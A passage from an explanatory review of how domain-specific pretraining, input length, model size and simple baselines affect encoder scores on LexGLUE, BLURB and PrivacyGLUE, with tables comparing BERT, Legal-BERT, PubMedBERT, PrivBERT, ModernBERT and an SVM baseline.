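On most GLUE tasks, the original BERT's score falls within the range of the 25 new models' scores. But it beats all of them on the task about Quora questions and scores lower on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. Sellam and colleagues think small differences in the training setup may partly explain this. Other properties vary much more than accuracy. In the experiment on gender bias, accuracy was 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, while the correlation that measured bias ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

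Enough fine-tuning runs on a benchmark can show that one released model is better than another, but showing that its method of domain-specific pretraining is better would ideally take several models pretrained in the same way. For a model like PrivBERT, which continues from an existing general model, Sellam and colleagues recommend starting from several general models, pretraining each one further on privacy policies, and comparing each result with its own starting point. This paired design removes the differences between the starting points from the comparison. A model pretrained from scratch, like Legal-BERT, has no starting model to be paired with, so detecting the same effect takes more models.

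The main obstacle to repeating pretraining is the computing time it takes. Each of the 25 BERT models took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, whereas Chalkidis and colleagues needed about six hours to fine-tune BERT on LEDGAR. Benchmark makers therefore have to work with the models that others have released. LexGLUE includes two models that separate teams pretrained on legal text, Legal-BERT and CaseLaw-BERT. Both beat all five general encoder models on SCOTUS and CaseHOLD, so a lucky pretraining run is an unlikely explanation for their lead on those two tasks. PrivacyGLUE has only one model pretrained on privacy policies, PrivBERT, so we can't tell from its ten fine-tuning seeds how much of the lead would remain if that pretraining were repeated on the same policies.

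## Document length, model size and simple baselines

BERT's macro-F1 on ECtHR A rises by about 10 points when it is given almost the full text of long cases instead of only their openings. Its pretraining and the labels stay the same, so the improvement does not come from legal knowledge. A larger general model can also make up for a lack of legal pretraining. On SCOTUS, a simple classifier based on word counts scores higher than every general encoder of about BERT's size.

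### The 512-token limit

BERT processes at most 512 tokens (word pieces or special markers) at a time, and its pretraining covered no later positions. Raising the limit takes much more computation because each layer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Standard software cuts off any text past the limit.

Truncation hardly affects LexGLUE's short texts. Lin and colleagues count an average of 33 words in an UNFAIR-ToS sentence and 113 in a LEDGAR paragraph, but about 1,200 in an EU law, 1,700 in a human-rights case and 6,900 in a Supreme Court opinion. Stammbach puts the average SCOTUS training document at about 8,000 tokens, so BERT would process roughly the first 6% of it. The opinion that Chalkidis and colleagues print as an example begins with a citation, a case number, dates and the names of the lawyers.

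For the two ECtHR tasks and SCOTUS, they therefore use a hierarchical version of BERT and the other encoders with a 512-token limit. It works in five steps:

1. The program divides the document into paragraphs and keeps up to 64 of them, with up to 128 tokens each. The maximum is 64 × 128 = 8,192 tokens.
2. BERT encodes each paragraph separately. The program keeps the 768 numbers that belong to the paragraph's opening marker.
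3. A second encoder, with only two layers, takes these lists as input and adjusts each one in the light of the others. Before this step, nothing in one paragraph can affect how the model represents another.
4. For each of the 768 positions, the program takes the highest value in any paragraph. This is called max pooling, and it gives one list for the whole document.
5. The classification layer turns this list into probabilities for the labels, as it does for a short text.

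Reading 64 paragraphs of 128 tokens separately takes about 1 million token comparisons per layer (64 × 128²), against 67 million for reading all 8,192 tokens at once. However, the model can relate distant passages only through their summaries. The second encoder also starts from random weights and has to be trained on a few thousand labelled documents, which Chalkidis and colleagues suspect lowers the scores.

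### What the hierarchical version gains

Chalkidis and colleagues used the development sets to compare hierarchical BERT with ordinary BERT, which read only the first 512 tokens. The first column of gains below comes from their chart of mean scores over five runs. A footnote in the same paper gives gains of 12.2, 10.6 and 3.5 instead, but they don't say which measure they used for these.

Lin and colleagues ran both versions with their own software, which provides an independent check on the test sets:

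| Task | Gain in LexGLUE, development macro-F1 | Gain in the re-run, test macro-F1 | Gain in the re-run, test micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 10.2 | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| ECtHR B | 7.5 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| SCOTUS | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.7 |

The two versions also differed in settings such as the learning rate. On the three tasks where both used ordinary BERT, those settings changed macro-F1 by at most 2 points, so most of the gain must come from giving the model more text.

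SCOTUS has the longest documents, but the gains from reading more text are mostly smallest there. Chalkidis and colleagues explain that the task is to classify documents by topic, whereas a human-rights case may require a model to combine facts that are far apart. On both ECtHR tasks, reading more text helps much more than legal pretraining does. When both models use the hierarchical version, Legal-BERT leads BERT by only 0.4 points of macro-F1 on ECtHR A and 1.3 on ECtHR B.

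Giving a model more text does not always improve its score. Lin and colleagues also tried the hierarchical version on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts, about a quarter of which exceed 512 tokens. The hierarchical version had a macro-F1 of 84.2, against 84.9 for ordinary BERT.

For EUR-LEX, LexGLUE uses ordinary encoders, which process less than half of an average law. Longformer can process 4,096 tokens, but its training times suggest that it processed EU laws almost eight times as fast as human-rights cases, so it probably also used only about 512 tokens of each law. If so, no encoder score in LexGLUE shows whether processing whole laws would improve results.

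### ModernBERT with 512 and 8,192 tokens

ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens in one pass, so it needs no second encoder. Stammbach fine-tuned it on SCOTUS with both limits, and did the same with versions further pretrained on US court opinions.

The micro-F1 and macro-F1 columns in Stammbach's tables appear to be swapped. The "best reported" earlier result has 65.9 under micro-F1 and 76.6 under macro-F1, but in LexGLUE these are CaseLaw-BERT's macro-F1 and micro-F1. The scores for RoBERTa-large have the same problem. ModernBERT's own scores fit this reading, since every encoder in LexGLUE has a much lower macro-F1 than micro-F1 on SCOTUS. With the columns corrected, the results are:

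| Model | Micro-F1, 512 tokens | Micro-F1, 8,192 tokens | Macro-F1, 512 tokens | Macro-F1, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 70.3 | 75.7 | 56.8 | 65.3 |
| ModernBERT-base with court opinions | 73.6 | 77.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 |
| ModernBERT-large | 72.7 | 77.9 | 63.0 | 68.6 |
| ModernBERT-large with court opinions | 76.8 | 78.5 | 67.0 | 69.3 |

Stammbach also pretrained a base and a large model from scratch, but the paper gives the two identical scores and error margins at 8,192 tokens. At least one set of figures is probably a copying error, so the table omits both models.

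All four models do better with the longer limit, and ModernBERT-base gains 8.5 points of macro-F1. Its pretraining corpus is roughly 500 times larger than BERT's, but this helps little when opinions are truncated. With 512 tokens it scores 56.8, only 0.9 points more than Lin and colleagues' truncated BERT.

The token limit also affects how useful legal pretraining appears to be. In the base model, pretraining on court opinions adds 4.7 points of macro-F1 with 512 tokens but only 2.2 with 8,192. In the large model, it adds 4.0 and 0.7 points, and the 0.7 is within the margin of error. A model pretrained on court opinions can perhaps identify the topic from the opening, while a general model needs more of the text. Whatever the reason, a benchmark that truncates its documents may exaggerate the benefit of domain-specific pretraining for models that can process them in full.

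### RoBERTa-large and the legal models

Most encoders in LexGLUE have 12 layers and 110 to 150 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Chalkidis and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters but no legal pretraining. These are the test scores, with micro-F1 before macro-F1:

| Task | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | Legal-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 69.2 / 59.0 | 73.8 / 67.6 | 70.0 / 64.0 |
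| ECtHR B | 77.3 / 68.9 | 79.8 / 71.6 | 80.4 / 74.7 |
| SCOTUS | 71.6 / 62.0 | 75.5 / 66.3 | 76.4 / 66.5 |
| EUR-LEX | 71.9 / 57.9 | 72.5 / 58.1 | 72.1 / 57.4 |
| LEDGAR | 87.9 / 82.3 | 88.6 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 83.0 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 95.2 / 79.2 | 95.8 / 81.6 | 96.0 / 83.0 |
| CaseHOLD | 71.4 | 74.4 | 75.3 |

RoBERTa-large scores higher than RoBERTa-base on every task, though not all of the difference is due to size. Chalkidis and colleagues also trained the large model with a lower learning rate and raised the rate gradually at the start, because large models are sensitive to early adjustments. RoBERTa-large scores higher than Legal-BERT on three tasks and lower on four.

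RoBERTa-large's rank depends on which of two EUR-LEX scores is used. Chalkidis and colleagues report a micro-F1 of 72.5 in the paper but 67.9 on the project's leaderboard page. The page therefore lists the model's average as 79.4, behind Legal-BERT's 79.8. The paper's score would raise that average to 80.1 and put a general model first. On macro-F1, the paper's scores are 71.9 for RoBERTa-large and 72.0 for Legal-BERT. So a general model with about three times as many parameters, pretrained on 160 GB of text rather than 12 GB, roughly matches a legal one.

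The gains from using a larger model and from further pretraining on legal text can also add up. On CaseHOLD, Stammbach's ModernBERT scores 74.8 in the base size and 76.9 in the large size. Further pretraining on court opinions raises these scores to 76.1 and 78.6.

But smaller models sometimes do better. The leaderboard page includes results by Atreya Shankar, of PrivacyGLUE, for a small Legal-BERT with six layers. It scores a macro-F1 of 68.5 on SCOTUS, higher than the full-size Legal-BERT or RoBERTa-large, though it trails the full-size Legal-BERT by 3.0 points on EUR-LEX and 1.6 on LEDGAR.

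### The word-count baseline and its correction

LexGLUE's simplest model is a linear SVM, the type of classifier whose cut-offs Lin and colleagues tuned. It represents a document as a long list of weights, one for each word or short phrase in its vocabulary. The weighting scheme is called TF-IDF, for term frequency and inverse document frequency, and in its basic form it is

weight = (occurrences in the document) × ln(N / n)

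where N is the number of training documents and n is the number that contain the term. A word that occurs in every document gets a weight of zero, since ln 1 = 0. A term found in 50 of 5,000 opinions gets 4.6 each time it occurs. The SVM has no pretraining and ignores word order except within phrases of up to three words, but it can use words from anywhere in a document.

When the LexGLUE paper first came out, this baseline had the best score of any model on SCOTUS. The result was partly due to a bug. The program tried several settings for the SVM, chose the best, and then trained the model again on the training and development sets together. The encoders learned only from the training set. Yu-Chen Lin and Daniel Gonzalez reported the problem, and Chalkidis and colleagues corrected the scores in November 2022. The table gives micro-F1 before macro-F1:

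| Task | SVM, original | SVM, corrected | BERT | Legal-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | 64.5 / 51.7 | 62.6 / 48.9 | 71.2 / 63.6 | 70.0 / 64.0 |
| ECtHR B | 74.6 / 65.1 | 73.0 / 63.8 | 79.7 / 73.4 | 80.4 / 74.7 |
| SCOTUS | 78.2 / 69.5 | 74.0 / 64.4 | 68.3 / 58.3 | 76.4 / 66.5 |
| EUR-LEX | 71.3 / 51.4 | 63.4 / 47.9 | 71.4 / 57.2 | 72.1 / 57.4 |
| LEDGAR | 87.2 / 82.4 | 87.0 / 81.4 | 87.6 / 81.8 | 88.2 / 83.0 |
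| UNFAIR-ToS | 95.4 / 78.8 | 94.7 / 75.0 | 95.6 / 81.3 | 96.0 / 83.0 |

Micro-F1 falls most on EUR-LEX and SCOTUS, where drift seems to be strongest and training on the newer development documents is therefore especially useful. On EUR-LEX, these documents add only 9% more laws, but including them raised micro-F1 by 7.9 points. BERT benefits similarly. When Lin and colleagues trained it on both the training and development sets, its micro-F1 rose by 4.8 points on EUR-LEX and 4.3 on SCOTUS, but by only 0.5 on each ECtHR task.

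A year before the correction, Clavié and Alphonsus (2021) trained their own SVMs on LexGLUE in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Baseline*. Their SVMs scored 74.4 and 64.5 on SCOTUS, within half a point of the corrected values and far enough from the original ones that the gap could have raised suspicions.

The corrected SVM still beats all five general base-size encoders on SCOTUS, though it loses to both legal ones. Its lead over Longformer, the best of the five, is 1.1 points of micro-F1, or about 15 opinions, which is within the sampling error. BERT's published score of 68.3 is probably too low. Lin and colleagues reran LexGLUE's code and got a mean of 70.9, and Clavié and Alphonsus quote 70.5 from an early version of the LexGLUE paper. The SVM leads BERT by 5.7 points on the published score and by about 3 on the rerun.

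Lin and colleagues still quote the SVM's original score of 78.2 on SCOTUS in the July 2023 version of their paper, published after the correction, and say it beats the other models by a clear gap. Their own SVMs score about as high because they deliberately train them on both sets, which they call standard practice for linear methods. This is reasonable when building a classifier for use, since leaving out the most recent documents would be wasteful, but models in a ranking should all be trained on the same data.

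### What a strong baseline reveals

If an SVM does well on a task, word choice is enough to identify most of the labels. This is clearest on LEDGAR, where the corrected SVM's micro-F1 is only 1.3 points below the best base-size encoder's. Many contract paragraphs contain stock phrases that identify their topic. The severability clause in LexGLUE's examples, for instance, repeatedly uses "validity", "enforceability" and "provision". Sorting such paragraphs may be useful, but a score of 88 is poor evidence that a model understands what a contract requires of the parties.

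A baseline can also reveal that an encoder is badly configured. When Lin and colleagues first ran BERT on the ECtHR tasks, its micro-F1 was 2 to 3 points lower than the SVM's, even though BERT took hours to train on GPUs and the SVM took about 30 seconds on a CPU. They found that this was because their BERT was reading only the first 512 tokens. On SCOTUS, too, the SVM does well partly because the encoders have difficulty with long documents. ModernBERT-base, which has no special legal pretraining, beats the corrected SVM by 1.7 points of micro-F1 with 8,192 tokens but trails it by 3.7 with 512.

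Clavié and Alphonsus argue that encoders improve on SVMs much less in law than elsewhere. They find that the best BERT-type model's error rate (100 minus the score) is 85% lower than an SVM's on four general datasets but only 18% lower on six LexGLUE tasks. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the SVMs tested on the general datasets may have had far less training data than the BERT models. Those SVM scores come from a study of classifiers for small datasets.

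They offer three possible explanations for the small gains in law. The tasks may be too simple or their language not specialised enough, text classification may not need what encoders are good at, or encoders may still fail to capture legal concepts. The first two explanations fit LEDGAR. The large gains from longer input on the ECtHR tasks suggest another cause, which is that shorter inputs leave out relevant facts.

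On CaseHOLD, the SVM scores 22.4, barely above the 20 expected from guessing among five answers, while BERT scores 70.8. This gap is weak evidence that encoders are better suited to more complex tasks, because a classifier that only adds up word weights is bound to fail at this one. The court's text is the same for all five candidates, so it adds the same amount to each total and cannot affect which one is chosen. The task requires a model to compare two texts, but the model can be very small. BERT-Tiny, an encoder with just two layers, scores 68.3 on the leaderboard page, only 2.5 points below BERT. A better simple baseline would choose the candidate that shares the most words with the passage, but LexGLUE does not include one.

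## How domain-specific pretraining changes the ranking

Encoders pretrained on text from the field came first on all three benchmarks in the results published with each one: PubMedBERT on BLURB, Legal-BERT on LexGLUE and PrivBERT on PrivacyGLUE. Their lead over BERT does not show how much the specialised text contributed, because some of them also have a new vocabulary, more training steps or a stronger starting model, any of which can raise a score on its own.

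### From scratch or continued

A team that pretrains from scratch starts with random weights and usually builds a new vocabulary first. A program builds the vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining pieces that often occur together in the corpus, until it reaches a set size. With a biomedical corpus, a drug name such as "naloxone" gets its own entry.

A team can start with a general model's trained weights and continue training it to predict hidden words, now in text from the field. The model keeps what it has learned about ordinary English. It normally keeps its vocabulary too, because each entry has its own list of learned numbers, and a new entry would have none.

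Most early biomedical models took the second route and continued pretraining from a general model. Gu and colleagues argue that general text helps only if a field has little text of its own, whereas PubMed has more than 30 million abstracts and gains over a million a year. They also suspect that a model with a poor starting point may never fully recover. The practical argument for continuing is that someone else has already done the general pretraining.

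### PubMedBERT on BLURB

To test their view, Gu and colleagues pretrained PubMedBERT from scratch on 14 million PubMed abstracts, or 3.2 billion words. It is the same size as BERT, and the training took about five days on 16 graphics cards. They then fine-tuned it and several published models in the same way on all BLURB tasks:

| Model | Pretraining text | Starting point | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|
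| BERT | Wikipedia and books | random weights | 76.1 |
| BlueBERT | PubMed and clinical notes | BERT | 76.3 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB, mostly from the web | random weights | 76.5 |
| ClinicalBERT | clinical notes | BioBERT | 77.3 |
| SciBERT | biomedical and computer science papers | random weights | 78.9 |
| BioBERT | PubMed | BERT | 80.3 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMed | random weights | 81.2 |

RoBERTa had ten times as much pretraining text as BERT but scores only 0.4 points higher, while the models trained mainly on research papers score 3 to 5 points higher. The wrong kind of specialised text can lower scores. ClinicalBERT, which is BioBERT pretrained further on clinical notes, scores lower than BioBERT on 12 of the 13 datasets. The comparison is not exact, because ClinicalBERT may have started from the weaker of BioBERT's two versions.

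Comparing PubMedBERT with BioBERT helps in choosing between pretraining from scratch on biomedical text and continuing from a general-domain model. PubMedBERT, which was trained from scratch, leads on 11 of 13 datasets. This is fairly good evidence that it is better, but the size of its lead is uncertain because more than half of the 0.8-point difference in overall score comes from BIOSSES, whose test set has only 20 sentence pairs.

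Gu and colleagues also pretrained variants of PubMedBERT to find out what helps. In the table, the BLURB score is the average over six types of task, and BioASQ is one of the two question-answering datasets:

| Pretraining | Vocabulary | BLURB score | BioASQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| general text, then PubMed | general | 79.96 | 76.4 |
| general text, then PubMed | PubMed | 80.03 | 79.0 |
| PubMed only, half the time | PubMed | 80.23 | 79.4 |
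| PubMed only, full time | PubMed | 81.16 | 87.6 |

They conclude that the PubMed vocabulary helps and that general text gives no advantage. The second conclusion is better supported, because the models in the second and third rows were presumably trained on PubMed for about equally long, and the one first trained on Wikipedia and books did no better.

The evidence for the vocabulary is the 1.2-point gap between the first and last rows, which also differ in their starting points. BioASQ accounts for 0.9 of those points, and its test set is so small that the 11-point difference in accuracy amounts to about 16 questions. With BioASQ left out of the sum, the four variants are within half a point of each other.

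Training details unrelated to biomedicine can matter as much. Gu and colleagues normally hide all the pieces of a word at once, because a model can easily guess one missing piece of "naloxone" from the others. Hiding whole words adds 0.8 points over hiding single pieces with the general vocabulary, and 1.5 points with the PubMed vocabulary. A team that compares its new domain model with an older general one may therefore attribute a gain to the domain text when it came from a better training method.

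### BioLinkBERT and BLURB today

BioLinkBERT later improved on PubMedBERT without any new text. During pretraining, BERT restores hidden words and also predicts whether the second of two passages follows the first in the original document. *LinkBERT* (Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang, 2022) added a third possibility, that the second passage comes from a document the first one links to. In BioLinkBERT, the biomedical version, the links are citations between papers, so the model can use a cited paper to restore words hidden in the one that cites it.

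BioLinkBERT has the same size, corpus and main training settings as PubMedBERT but scores 83.4 on BLURB, compared with PubMedBERT's 81.1. This gain is almost three times PubMedBERT's lead over BioBERT. About two thirds of it comes from question answering, where accuracy on PubMedQA rises from 55.8 to 70.2. The base model is a point behind PubMedBERT on JNLPBA, a test of finding the names of genes, proteins and cells, in Yasunaga and colleagues' table, although they report improvement on all tasks. A larger BioLinkBERT scores 84.3, the best result on BLURB in 2022.

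That record is poor evidence about current biomedical encoders, because some new ones were released without BLURB results. For example, *MrBERT* (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) tested its biomedical model on retrieval and on finding names in Spanish texts, so its results don't show where the model would rank on BLURB.

### Legal-BERT and CaseLaw-BERT on LexGLUE

Both legal models in LexGLUE started from random weights and have legal vocabularies. Legal-BERT's 12 GB of text come from both Europe and the US, while CaseLaw-BERT's 37 GB are all US court decisions. The table shows their leads in macro-F1 over BERT and over the best of the five general encoders of similar size:

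| Task | Legal-BERT, lead over BERT | Legal-BERT, lead over best general | CaseLaw-BERT, lead over BERT | CaseLaw-BERT, lead over best general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTUS | 8.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| CaseHOLD | 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| ECtHR A | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| ECtHR B | 1.3 | 1.3 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| EUR-LEX | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| LEDGAR | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

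Chalkidis and colleagues put the benefit of legal pretraining at about 2 to 4 points on the two tasks that use US case law, SCOTUS and CaseHOLD. They suggest that these tasks have the most specialised language. The 8.2-point lead over BERT on SCOTUS is probably too large, since BERT scored higher when Lin and colleagues reran it. On the other five tasks, the legal models gain little or nothing, and many of the differences are small enough to come from the choice of random seed.

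CaseLaw-BERT has the second-highest average macro-F1 of the seven encoders on LexGLUE, but only because of the two tasks about US cases. Over the other five tasks, Legal-BERT would still be first and CaseLaw-BERT would be fourth, behind Longformer and plain BERT. Chalkidis and colleagues conclude that specialising in one narrow branch of law brings no benefit. CaseLaw-BERT was trained on three times as much legal text as Legal-BERT and for twice as many steps, yet it only matches Legal-BERT on the tasks about US cases.

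CaseLaw-BERT's lead over BERT may partly reflect longer training, since it was trained for two million steps and BERT for one million. Legal-BERT was trained for the same number of steps as BERT, with the same batch size, so those two models differ mainly in their text and vocabulary.

### When legal pretraining helps

The team that built CaseLaw-BERT measured this effect. At the time, earlier studies had found little benefit from legal pretraining, which was puzzling because lawyers regard their language as distinctive. Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Pretraining Help?*, suspected that the existing tasks were too easy or too unlike the pretraining text. They created CaseHOLD as a harder test and compared four models:

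| Model | Pretraining steps | Overruling | Terms of Service | CaseHOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 million | 95.8 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
| BERT, continued on general text | 2 million | 95.8 | 77.3 | 62.3 |
| BERT, continued on US decisions | 2 million | 96.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| CaseLaw-BERT | 2 million | 97.4 | 78.7 | 69.5 |

In the Overruling task, a model predicts whether a sentence overrules an earlier case. In the Terms of Service task, which uses the data behind UNFAIR-ToS, it predicts only whether a clause is potentially unfair. The scores are F1, averaged over ten ways of splitting the data, so they cannot be compared with LexGLUE's.

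Pretraining on legal text clearly helps on CaseHOLD. A million extra steps on Wikipedia raise BERT's score by 1.0 point, whereas a million on court decisions raise it by 6.7. CaseLaw-BERT scores another 1.5 points higher, but it differs from the BERT model given extra training on court decisions in both vocabulary and starting point, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

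The results on Terms of Service are the opposite. CaseLaw-BERT beats ordinary BERT by 6.5 points, but BERT gains 5.1 of those points from more training on general text. A model that spent the same steps on court decisions scores lower than BERT with this extra general training. This is not surprising, because consumer contracts have little in common with court decisions.

Zheng and colleagues score how specialised a task is by comparing the errors that BERT and a version further pretrained on legal text make on it before any fine-tuning. Of the three tasks, CaseHOLD scores as the most specialised and Terms of Service as the least, which matches the order of CaseLaw-BERT's gains over the longer-trained BERT (7.2, 1.6 and 1.4 points). Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, particularly when two of the gains are almost equal. It is also unclear what the score measures, since an encoder's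 classification layer has random weights before fine-tuning.

Domain-specific pretraining helps more when labelled examples are scarce, because the model has to rely more on its pretraining. With a single training example from CaseHOLD, the model further pretrained on court decisions leads the longer-trained BERT by 17.6 points, but with the full training set of about 42,500 examples it leads by only 5.9. Most LexGLUE tasks have thousands of training examples, so the benchmark may understate how much a law firm with only a few hundred labelled documents would benefit from legal pretraining.

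### PrivBERT's lead over RoBERTa and BERT

PrivBERT averages 3.6 points higher than BERT across PrivacyGLUE's seven tasks, using macro-F1 for six tasks and ordinary F1 for PolicyQA. But PrivBERT is RoBERTa with further pretraining on a million website privacy policies, and RoBERTa already beats BERT by 1.5 points. Only PrivBERT's lead over RoBERTa can plausibly come from the privacy policies. That lead averages 2.1 points and ranges from 0.4 on Policy-Detection to 4.0 on PI-Extract.

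PrivBERT also trained for longer than RoBERTa, so its training text may not be the only reason it scores higher. Legal-RoBERTa provides a rough check, because it also continues RoBERTa's training, on court cases and patents, and it scores 0.4 points lower than RoBERTa on average. Extra training alone therefore seems unlikely to explain PrivBERT's gain, though the two models may have had different amounts of it.

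Shankar and colleagues point out that the legal models do worse than RoBERTa, and take this as evidence that privacy policies are a separate domain from law. Legal-BERT does trail RoBERTa on five of the seven tasks and ties on one. However, it has BERT's design and never had RoBERTa's 160 GB of text, so the comparison mostly reflects RoBERTa's advantage over BERT. The fairer comparisons are these:

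| Specialised model | General model to compare it with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBERT | RoBERTa, its starting point | +2.1 |
| Legal-RoBERTa | RoBERTa, its starting point | −0.4 |
| Legal-BERT | BERT, which has the same design | +0.4 |

Pretraining on legal text makes little difference here. This supports Shankar and colleagues' view that it is no substitute for pretraining on privacy policies, and is stronger evidence for that view than their own comparison with RoBERTa.

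PLUE, the other privacy benchmark, includes a comparison with the starting model by design. Chi and colleagues continued pretraining four general encoders on privacy policies from websites and mobile apps. On average across the nine F1 scores they report, RoBERTa gains 2.2 points, Electra 2.4 and BERT 3.0. RoBERTa's gain is almost exactly PrivBERT's lead in PrivacyGLUE, which is reassuring, although the two benchmarks share most of their datasets.

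The fourth encoder, SpanBERT, gains 9.2 points on average and 29 on a task about the data that mobile apps collect. Before the extra pretraining, it scored far below the other models, so some of its fine-tuning runs may have failed. If so, the continued pretraining mainly made SpanBERT easier to fine-tune rather than adding knowledge about privacy. Chi and colleagues say that all four models improve on every task, but Electra drops by 0.9 points on OPP-115 and SpanBERT by 1.4 on one part of PI-Extract.

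### Court opinions and ModernBERT

BERT and RoBERTa are old models with little pretraining by current standards. In June 2026, Stammbach examined whether further pretraining on legal text still helps ModernBERT, which had already been trained on two trillion tokens. He continued pretraining the base and large versions on 8.3 million US court opinions (13 billion words). He also pretrained two models of the same design from scratch on the same opinions, with CaseLaw-BERT's vocabulary.

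The tests include two retrieval tasks besides SCOTUS and CaseHOLD. In LePaRD, a model gets the text that leads up to a quotation in a court opinion and has to find the quoted passage. In BarExam QA, it gets a hypothetical case from a bar exam and has to find the relevant legal paragraph. The scores for these two are the percentage of cases in which the right passage is among the model's first ten suggestions. SCOTUS scores are macro-F1, after correction of the swapped columns. All scores are means over five seeds with 95% intervals:

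| Task | Size | ModernBERT | Continued on opinions | From scratch on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTUS | base | 65.3 ± 0.8 | 67.5 ± 0.9 | 63.4 ± 0.9 |
| SCOTUS | large | 68.6 ± 1.2 | 69.3 ± 1.1 | unreliable |
| CaseHOLD | base | 74.8 ± 0.3 | 76.1 ± 0.2 | 74.9 ± 0.4 |
| CaseHOLD | large | 76.9 ± 0.7 | 78.6 ± 0.1 | 75.0 ± 0.7 |
| LePaRD | base | 70.6 ± 0.1 | 71.5 ± 0.0 | 72.2 ± 0.0 |
| LePaRD | large | 73.9 ± 0.1 | 74.8 ± 0.1 | 73.4 ± 0.0 |
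| BarExam QA | base | 2.6 ± 0.3 | 5.3 ± 0.6 | 6.5 ± 0.4 |
| BarExam QA | large | 5.7 ± 0.4 | 11.8 ± 0.8 | 10.5 ± 0.0 |

Continued pretraining raises scores on every task, mostly by 1 to 3 points. The large model gains more than that on BarExam QA, and its 0.7-point gain on SCOTUS is inconclusive. The intervals do not account for sampling error.

Pretraining from scratch works less well for classification. On CaseHOLD, the base model only matches the general ModernBERT, and the large model does worse. The large model has no reliable test score on SCOTUS because of the probable copying error, but it trails the general ModernBERT by 2.0 points on the development set. These results contradict those of Gu and colleagues, most likely because starting from scratch now means giving up far more general text. PubMed's 3.2 billion words were about as many as BERT was trained on, whereas the court opinions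 are only about a hundredth the size of ModernBERT's pretraining text.

Pretraining from scratch sometimes works best for retrieval. After fine-tuning, it gives the best base model on both retrieval tasks, though continued pretraining gives the best large model on both. When Stammbach tested the models on LePaRD without fine-tuning, the from-scratch model was best in both sizes. He suggests that a specialised vocabulary helps retrieval more than it helps classification, because in retrieval the model has to match particular terms.

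The general ModernBERT-base still trails the older Legal-BERT slightly, by 1.2 points on SCOTUS and 0.5 on CaseHOLD, despite far more pretraining and the ability to read whole opinions. The version with continued pretraining on court opinions beats Legal-BERT by 1.0 points on SCOTUS and 0.8 on CaseHOLD. LexGLUE reports selected runs, which probably overstates Legal-BERT's lead over the general model and understates how far it trails the legal one.

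### MrBERT

Tamayo and colleagues found still smaller gains in English. Their MrBERT is a multilingual encoder with ModernBERT's architecture and about six trillion tokens of general pretraining. They continued pretraining one copy on 9 billion tokens of legal text and another on 24 billion tokens of biomedical text, mostly English with some Spanish. The legal version's average over five English tasks rose from 53.6 to 54.3. The biomedical version's average over four English tasks fell from 25.1 to 24.7.

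With Spanish tasks included, the biomedical average rises by 2.3 points, from 46.2 to 48.6. Nearly all of this gain comes from one retrieval task, AbSanitas, where the score rises from 34.2 to 51.0. But another version of MrBERT, adapted to Spanish and English without dedicated biomedical training, scores 53.5 on the same task, so the gain may come more from adaptation to Spanish than from biomedical training. On one of the English legal retrieval tasks, the old Legal-BERT beats all the newer models, scoring 63.4 against 58.0 for the legal MrBERT.

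Comparing each model with its own general counterpart suggests that specialised text helps less as general pretraining grows:

| General model | General pretraining | Text added | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16 GB | US court decisions | CaseHOLD | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa | 160 GB | privacy policies | PrivacyGLUE, average | 2.1 |
| ModernBERT-base | 2 trillion tokens | US court opinions | CaseHOLD | 1.3 |
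| MrBERT | 6 trillion tokens | legal text | 5 English legal tasks | 0.7 |
| MrBERT | 6 trillion tokens | biomedical text | 4 English biomedical tasks | −0.4 |

The gain for BERT is measured against the version trained equally long. The tests differ from row to row, and even the two CaseHOLD rows use different splits, so the table shows only a tendency. One possible reason for this tendency is that very large general corpora already contain specialised text. ModernBERT's developers did not disclose what its training corpus contained. Continued pretraining still helped, so Stammbach guesses that the corpus included little case law.

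### What could explain the gains

A better vocabulary is a more convincing explanation for the gains in biomedicine than in law. Texts in BLURB's datasets are 17% to 40% longer in word pieces with BERT's general vocabulary than with PubMedBERT's biomedical one. The average BioASQ text falls from 702 pieces to 541 with PubMedBERT's vocabulary, so the model cuts off less text at its 512-piece limit. SCOTUS opinions, by contrast, are only 1.9% longer with ModernBERT's vocabulary than with a legal one, and 3.7% longer with RoBERTa's. Most legal terms are ordinary English words with special meanings, which a general vocabulary can already represent. PrivBERT and the legal models made by continued pretraining also improved without a new vocabulary.

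Another possibility is that the models' pretraining data included the test documents. BLURB's texts and PubMedBERT's pretraining corpus both come from PubMed, so the corpus probably includes many of the test abstracts, though without their labels. The risk is greater for CaseHOLD, because pretraining on the full decision exposes a model to the correct answer in its original place.

Zheng and colleagues built CaseHOLD from a random tenth of the decisions and kept that tenth out of CaseLaw-BERT's pretraining. The 5.7-point gain from legal text therefore cannot come from pretraining on the same decisions, although the pretraining text may include other courts' summaries of the same rulings in similar words. Stammbach describes no such precaution, so his smaller gains on CaseHOLD and SCOTUS could partly reflect overlap. He could check this for SCOTUS by removing the 1,400 test opinions from his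 corpus of 8.3 million and repeating the pretraining, which took three days or less on a single graphics card.

However, overlap between pretraining and test documents is unlikely to be the main explanation. Legal-BERT's corpus includes EU legislation and European Court of Human Rights cases, so it may well contain test documents from EUR-LEX and the two ECtHR tasks, yet its lead over BERT on these three tasks is only 0.2 to 1.3 points.

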